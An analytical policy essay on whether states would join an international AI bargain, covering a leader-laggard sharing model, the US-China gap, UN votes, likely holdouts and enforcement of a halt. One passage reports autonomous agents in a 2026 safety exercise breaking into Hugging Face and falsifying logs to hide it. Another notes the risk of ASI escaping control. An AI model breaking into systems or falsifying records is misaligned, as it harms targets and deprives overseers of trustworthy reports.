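The timing of the nuclear treaty fits the vulnerability argument, but also other explanations. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American and Soviet attempts at cooperation, says that the settlement over sharing nuclear weapons within NATO led to the treaty. It also describes a halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 and broke down in 1961, when both countries already had hydrogen bombs. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military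 restraint, says that nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has fallen apart in recent years, although they can still do each other terrible damage. Vulnerability may have been necessary for the treaty, but it has not been enough to keep governments cooperating.

Some strategists think AI could produce a vulnerability of its own. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure and would do so if its rival tried to dominate. Stafford and Trager leave sabotage for later work, but it could change their result. A laggard too far behind to win could still stop the leader from winning, so the leader would have a reason to bargain even at a gap of 3 or more. But the threat would have to be believable, and carrying it out could start a war.

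### What the model leaves out

In practice, the leader would have to satisfy many laggards, not just the one in a two-state bargain. Some would be close behind and others far back, so an offer that suited one might be too small or too generous for another. Some could also turn to a different supplier. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) suggests that rivalry between Washington and Beijing makes it easier for poorer countries to obtain technology and bargain over it. A deal that calmed the rivalry could leave those countries with less technology and less bargaining power.

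The leader in the model never has to stop its research. With the example's values, it would reach TAI after 25 periods on average, and the laggard would then lose 4 per period forever, having given up its chance to win. The deal reduces accidents before then because only one state does research. It does not address the danger that TAI itself might harm its owner, since the model treats TAI only as a prize. Scher and colleagues worry most about this danger, and Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban might be better for the most dangerous technologies.

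The model also assumes that shared knowledge is safe. The software that found 40,000 toxic molecules for a small drug company would count as basic AI, and a laggard that received it could cause harm without making any mistake. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in their model, in which a leader considers transferring technology with military uses to a laggard while both countries spend on arms. Even research on making AI safer can be risky to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that the risk depends on the area, partly because some joint work could advance dangerous capabilities.

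AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value rises continuously, without the sudden change that comes with a first bomb. If so, being first to any particular breakthrough may matter less than Stafford and Trager suppose, and their low-stakes example suggests that the leader would then refuse to share.

### Where the United States and China stand

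The model measures the gap in discoveries, but people who compare AI systems usually measure it in months. Estimates published since 2025 have mostly put the best Chinese models between a few months and about a year behind the best American ones. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag by a similar amount, partly because many of the best are Chinese. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the American model it most resembled.

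Converting a lag in months into a gap in discoveries requires a guess about the pace of research. If the leader makes an important discovery every three months, a six-month lag is a gap of 2 and a nine-month lag is a gap of 3. With the paper's values, a gap of 2 would allow a deal and a gap of 3 would lead to a race. No benchmark is precise enough to tell these apart, and the two governments might disagree about which gap they face. If research speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a wider gap in discoveries.

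The American government has not behaved like a leader looking for a deal. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The National Institute for Public Policy (July 2026), an American defence research group, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning the race. The model suggests two possible reasons. Washington may think it is too far ahead to need a bargain, in which case evidence that China was catching up could change its mind. Or basic AI may already be worth so much that sharing it would be unattractive whatever the gap between the two countries. The second reason is quite plausible given AI's commercial value, and it would be much harder to fix.

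Releasing open-weight models gives away part of what the leader would offer in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager point out that limiting the spread of a technology also preserves its value as something to trade. A laggard that can download a strong model for free has less reason to promise anything in exchange for access. It would still lack the knowledge and the chips to train the next model, so the leader would have to offer those instead.

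Vermeer (2024) makes a similar distinction in another RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. He thinks a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he suggests looking to the rules for genetic engineering. By his criteria, a bargain between Washington and Beijing could cover only the largest training runs.

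## Which states would probably stay outside an AI bargain?

There is no AI bargain to sign yet, so this section forecasts the likely holdouts from how governments have voted, what their leaders have said and how they behaved over the nuclear treaty. On that evidence, the United States is the most likely to refuse. In the 1960s, it and the Soviet Union wrote the nuclear treaty and spent years persuading other states to join. The United States now leads in AI, but it has so far objected even to a UN panel of scientists.

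India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the nuclear treaty because each had a dangerous rival and no reliable protector. Being able to build a bomb also mattered, at least later, and objections in principle mattered less. For AI, the nearest thing to a security guarantee would be an ally that shares its AI systems and helps defend the country against those built by others. The equivalent of being able to build a bomb would be having the chips, electricity and skilled people to train a leading model.

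Whether a government joined would also depend on the terms. Under a bargain of shared rules, such as O'Keefe's or Belfield's, the leading countries could keep building more powerful systems if they accepted common safety rules and shared some of the benefits. Under a halt, such as the one in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, every country would stop at the same ceiling. Some governments would probably accept shared rules but refuse a halt, or the reverse.

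### What governments have signed and voted for

| Date | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on AI | China, France and India signed; the United States and Britain refused |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Passed without a vote |
| February 2026 | General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against |
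| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration on AI | The United States and China both endorsed it |
| November 2026 | Plan for an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 | Agreed by consensus, with no commitment to binding rules |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the UN's role in AI | 79 to 57 in committee |

Neither summit text is binding, so the United States gave up nothing by endorsing the one from New Delhi. Its actions at the UN are more informative. It let the resolution creating the AI panel pass without a vote (Swiss FDFA, 2025), but less than six months later it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Yet the panel's job is to publish an annual report on existing research,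 and it cannot regulate anyone.

American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel alongside Russia and China, AP (2026) reported. In November many of those allies opposed Russia's draft resolution, which covers only non-military AI. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolize AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to the Russian news site Nakanune (2026), and North Korea co-sponsored it. Sputnik counted 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

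The 57 votes against the draft are weak evidence of whether those governments would join an AI bargain. EconoTimes reports that Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland complained on the European Union's behalf that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun.

The votes in favour are also weak evidence of who would join, because the draft would not require its supporters to give anything up. In 1968 Pakistan and Israel voted to commend the nuclear treaty and then stayed out. A refusal is usually better evidence, since a government that objects to a panel of scientists is unlikely to welcome inspectors.

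### The four conditions applied to AI

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the last column is an inference.

| State | Main rival | Outside protection | Leading AI within reach | Objection in principle | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Needs none | Yes | Strong, to international control | Refuse both, but perhaps lead a club of allies |
| China | United States | None | Yes | Strong, to American dominance | Refuse an American-led club, consider a halt |
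| India | China and Pakistan | None by treaty | Not yet | Strong, to unequal rules | Join shared rules if they are equal |
| France | Russia | NATO and its own bomb | Partly | Some, to dependence on others | Join shared rules, hesitate over a halt |
| Russia | United States and its allies | None | Not yet | Strong, to Western dominance | Join for civilian AI only |
| Israel | Iran | American arms but no treaty | Partly | Hardly any | Join, but exempt military work |
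| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Iran | American forces and promises | With imported chips | None apparent | Join |
| North Korea | South Korea and the United States | Treaties with China and Russia | No | Strong, to inspection | Refuse, or join and cheat |
| Iran | Israel and the United States | None | No | Strong, to inspection | Support a declaration, resist inspectors |

### The United States

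In the 1960s Washington could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons alone, so it had to offer other governments something. It needs their consent less for AI, because a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips. It can block sales of those chips without promising anything in return or letting anyone inspect American data centres. This may be the main reason to expect the United States to stay outside an AI bargain, and it would also apply under presidents less hostile to the United Nations than Trump.

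Trump also objects on principle. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. In September he had told the United Nations that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay ahead, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). A halt would take away that lead, and Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their own plan.

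A club of allies with common safety rules would be easier for Washington to accept. While objecting to the UN panel in February, the American representative said the administration would support "like-minded nations" working together on AI. Such a club could resemble O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, but only if the United States held its own companies to the rules.

Fear of AI is the best reason to think the United States might join a stricter agreement. Trump says AI has "some bad elements" that need careful handling. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than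 they were. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

She speaks for herself, and no such bill is close to becoming law. But a worse accident could quickly change many politicians' views. Trump's dislike of "globalist" rules also wouldn't stop him from making a deal directly with Xi Jinping, outside the United Nations. Washington and Moscow settled the central articles of the nuclear treaty in much the same way, through private talks.

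### China and the dialogue with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said the first meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, does not imply that the two governments are discussing a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

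In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that AI talks between the United States and China had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks includes this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had asked for joint work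 to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but the Chinese one is much vaguer and does not mention weapons.

The warning channel needs more work before it is useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

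The dialogue does not limit what either country may build. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. But a modest start does not rule out a larger agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when they were deadlocked over nuclear weapons in Germany, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later.

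China's public position is much friendlier to international rules than America's. At the UN Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, CNews reports. He accused some major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly. At a July conference in Shanghai, Xi offered to help developing countries build up their AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

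China risks little by using this language while the United States is refusing anyway, just as Pakistan could safely offer to join the nuclear treaty if India did. China would probably reject any bargain that made the American lead permanent. It would also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the American H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind, but each year of progress makes an offer of American chips less attractive.

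A halt might suit China better than shared rules, because a country that is behind gives up less by stopping, and China and the United States would stop at the same ceiling. The MIRI draft would also make China a founding member with a veto, a better position than it had in 1968. Self-interest is therefore the best reason to expect China to join. China would show it was sincere if it still wanted a halt after the United States had agreed to one.

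### India and France

India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 is a reason to expect it to refuse an AI bargain too. It still has China as a rival and no ally bound by treaty to defend it. In 2008 the nuclear exporters gave it access to reactors and uranium without requiring it to disarm, so if the first AI bargain seemed unequal, India could stay out and expect a better offer later.

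India's recent conduct suggests that it might join. It co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, and voted for Russia's resolution on wider access to AI. These choices fit a government that wants influence over the rules and a share of the technology. India is also further from the leading AI systems than it was from a bomb in 1968, so it would give up less by joining.

Whether India joined would probably depend on the terms. The nuclear treaty would have required India to renounce the bomb while China kept it, which was Indian officials' main complaint. A halt to AI development would put both countries under the same limits. But the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues at first reserves the governing council for the United States and China, and India would be very unlikely to accept China as one of the two governments running the system. The draft would allow the council to expand,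 and an early seat for India might be the easiest way to bring it in.

France stayed outside the nuclear treaty until 1992, although it announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. It disliked depending on the superpowers and already had its own bomb. It has a similar attitude to AI, and has tried to build up French companies as an alternative to American ones. France would have the same objection to a regime run by Washington and Beijing.

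But France has much less reason to fear being left out of AI rules than it did in 1968. It belongs to NATO, hosted the Paris summit, and is a member of the European Union, which welcomed the UN panel in February. France would probably join a bargain of shared rules, especially if Europeans had helped to write them. It might refuse to join a halt at first but quietly follow most of the terms, as it did with the nuclear treaty.

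### Russia

Russia wrote the November resolution and presents itself as the defender of countries shut out of AI. Its draft leaves out military uses, and its UN ambassador sees no reason for more limits on military AI, according to the Russian site 72News (2026). That month Russia, Israel and the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, though nearly 100 countries wanted a treaty soon. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

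These positions suggest that Russia would welcome a bargain that shared civilian AI but refuse one that opened military computing to inspectors. Russia is at war in Ukraine and has little trust in Western inspection. Its refusal would leave a large gap in inspections, because the same chips can train both civilian and military models.

Russia's weakness in AI is the best reason to think it might accept more. Sanctions limit its supply of advanced chips, and neither of the leading AI countries is likely to let it catch up. A limit on American and Chinese AI would restrain the two countries Russia can least match, with Russia giving up almost nothing. The Soviet Union supported the nuclear treaty for a similar reason, since it stood to gain most from a ban on West German nuclear weapons.

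### Israel and the Gulf states

Israel's rivals are as dangerous as they were in 1968, and it still has no defence treaty. It aligned itself with the EU statement welcoming the UN panel, but its opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons is probably a better guide to what it would refuse. Israel relies heavily on military technology, so it would not want foreigners examining how its army uses AI.

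Israel could still join a bargain that dealt mainly with very large training runs. It depends on American chips, and a data centre drawing several gigawatts would be harder to hide in a small country than Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona was. An Iranian promise of restraint would also be more useful to Israel if inspectors could check it, although Israeli officials distrust such promises after Iraq and Libya cheated on theirs.

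Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seem the most likely of these countries to join. They have the money and energy for big data centres, but they import the chips and rely on the United States for protection. South Korea and Taiwan were in a similar position when American pressure ended their nuclear weapons work. Neither Gulf state is known to object in principle to international rules on AI.

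But they could profit from staying out, because a company that disliked the rules at home could rent computing from a country that had not signed. Nuclear suppliers worried less about this, because foreign companies do not openly rent bomb programmes. The new American limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres address one version of the problem. Gulf governments also keep on good terms with Washington's rivals, as Qatar's vote for the Russian draft showed. If China offered them chips without conditions, the United States would have less influence over them.

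### North Korea and Iran

North Korea co-sponsored the Russian draft but says the nuclear treaty does not bind it under any circumstances. These positions are consistent, since the draft would give North Korea a claim to technology without imposing inspections. The country has very few advanced chips and little chance of training a leading model. It would probably refuse any bargain that brought inspectors back.

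North Korea might still join if members received chips. It reportedly joined the nuclear treaty because the Soviet Union offered it power reactors, and it then spent years avoiding inspection. Such a member could be worse for the other parties than a holdout, because it would receive benefits and have a say in the rules while secretly ignoring them. A supplier could reduce this risk by offering only access to models that run on the supplier's own computers.

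Iran has more scientists and industry than North Korea and a stronger grievance. It told the UN in February that the voices of developing countries must be heard, and it voted for Russia's draft. But Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites that Iran had opened to the IAEA, and its leaders would suspect that a list of their data centres would be used to choose targets.

The best reason to think Iran might join is its attachment to the nuclear treaty, despite all the withdrawal bills. Membership gives it legal standing and some diplomatic support from Russia and China. An AI bargain could offer the same, plus technology that sanctions now deny it, in return for giving up systems it has little prospect of building soon.

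### How many holdouts could the bargain bear?

The nuclear treaty has lasted more than half a century, even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it or claim to be. Their bombs made the world more dangerous, but none of these states has used one in war, and each is mainly concerned with its own region. So the treaty's members could reasonably decide that it was still worth keeping.

Supporters of a halt say that ASI leaves no such margin. The 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, whose argument Scher and colleagues start from, has a draft treaty on its website that describes a single ASI built by a non-signatory as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". That comparison assumes that an ASI built with present methods would escape its owner's control. Someone who thinks that unlikely could treat a foreign ASI as a grave military problem, much like a new nuclear power.

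Even if the comparison is right, it applies only to a holdout that builds ASI, and most could not. Suppose a country with its own chips and researchers has a 2 per cent chance of building ASI in any given year, and a country without them has a 0.1 per cent chance. Over twenty years, one capable holdout would create a risk of about 33 per cent, and four weak ones together a risk of about 8 per cent. These percentages are invented, but with any similar figures, which countries stay out matters far more than how many do.

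Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's leading systems, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to ASI.

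On these figures, a halt without either the United States or China would be almost worthless. Shared rules could last longer than a halt if a large state stayed out, because their main purpose is to keep dangerous systems away from criminals and reckless governments, and each additional member helps. Belfield expected China to stay outside his agency at first. But with an unregulated rival of that size, members would face constant pressure to relax their own rules.

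### What the parties would do about holdouts

Scher and colleagues expect few holdouts because they think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The parties would start by banning exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them to states that still refused, and would work to stop smuggling. They could then impose economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country were still working towards ASI, the parties could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its efforts, presumably including sabotage and military strikes.

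The treaty text on the book's website is stricter in one respect. Only parties could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to ASI without supervision. Under their 1992 rule, the nuclear exporters refused new sales to India, but India kept the reactors it had. Under this text, a holdout with a large stock of chips would be breaking the rule from the first day, even if it had bought the chips legally. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that other parties took to prevent ASI development in non-member states.

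The legal objection is that a treaty does not bind a country that has not accepted it. Parties can lawfully refuse to sell such a country chips, but the UN Charter allows them to attack its data centres only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A government that bombed a data centre without that authorisation to stop a training run would have to argue that it was defending itself against an attack that had not happened and that the other side might not intend. Israel made a similar argument after bombing Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, and the Council unanimously condemned the strike.

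The Security Council could remove much of this difficulty by making the limits binding on all states, as it made disarmament binding on North Korea in 2006. A deal between the United States and China would have clear legal authority over other states only if Russia, France and Britain supported the resolution or at least did not veto it.

Escalation is a more serious problem. Seven of the countries in the table above have nuclear weapons, and a threat to strike India or Russia over a data centre would be either empty or extremely dangerous. Force has had mixed results even against countries without the bomb. Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret plants after the 1981 strike on its reactor, and inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since the 2025 attacks. A strike could destroy a holdout's chips, but a copy of its model could survive on a few disks elsewhere.

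Scher and colleagues also admit that because their agreement lets countries keep their chips, one that broke away might build ASI quickly, leaving others little time to act. If governments had dismantled the chips and factories, the same country might need a decade or more to replace them, which would give diplomacy and sanctions time to work. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Their treaty text includes a process for settling disputes, which they hope would prevent unnecessary "protective actions."

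Many governments would also think the arrangement unfair, because two countries that had made the technology dangerous would decide what everyone else could own and punish those that refused. Indian diplomats said much the same of the nuclear treaty, and Russia's resolution shows that some governments are already receptive to this complaint. Supporters of the MIRI draft can answer that its ceiling also applies to the two leading countries, unlike the nuclear treaty's ban. That answer would persuade more people if other countries had a real say in when to use force.

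### Would a few states be enough?

An agreement could avoid much of this coercion if only a few governments had to join. Almost all frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, and the supply of advanced chips depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands. If these four governments and perhaps a few others with important chip factories, such as South Korea and Japan, agreed on limits, nobody else could train a leading model soon. Coe and Vaynman offer some support for this idea. They think the nuclear treaty worked because two superpowers first agreed between themselves.

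Scher and colleagues partly accept this. They believe a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. The disagreement is about whether the small group could leave everyone else alone. It could if controlling chips is enough, but otherwise it would have to monitor, and sometimes coerce, countries that had never agreed to the bargain.

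Controlling chips is probably enough for a while, but it would become less effective as researchers found cheaper ways to train models. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper, and many more countries and some private groups could afford it. A ban on research inside the small group would slow the trend, but scientists elsewhere could carry on.

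A small agreement would therefore work best as a way to gain time. In its first few years, the founders could offer India, France and others a part in running it, before those countries could build dangerous systems of their own. The nuclear powers offered India acceptable terms only after it had its own reactors and had tested a device.
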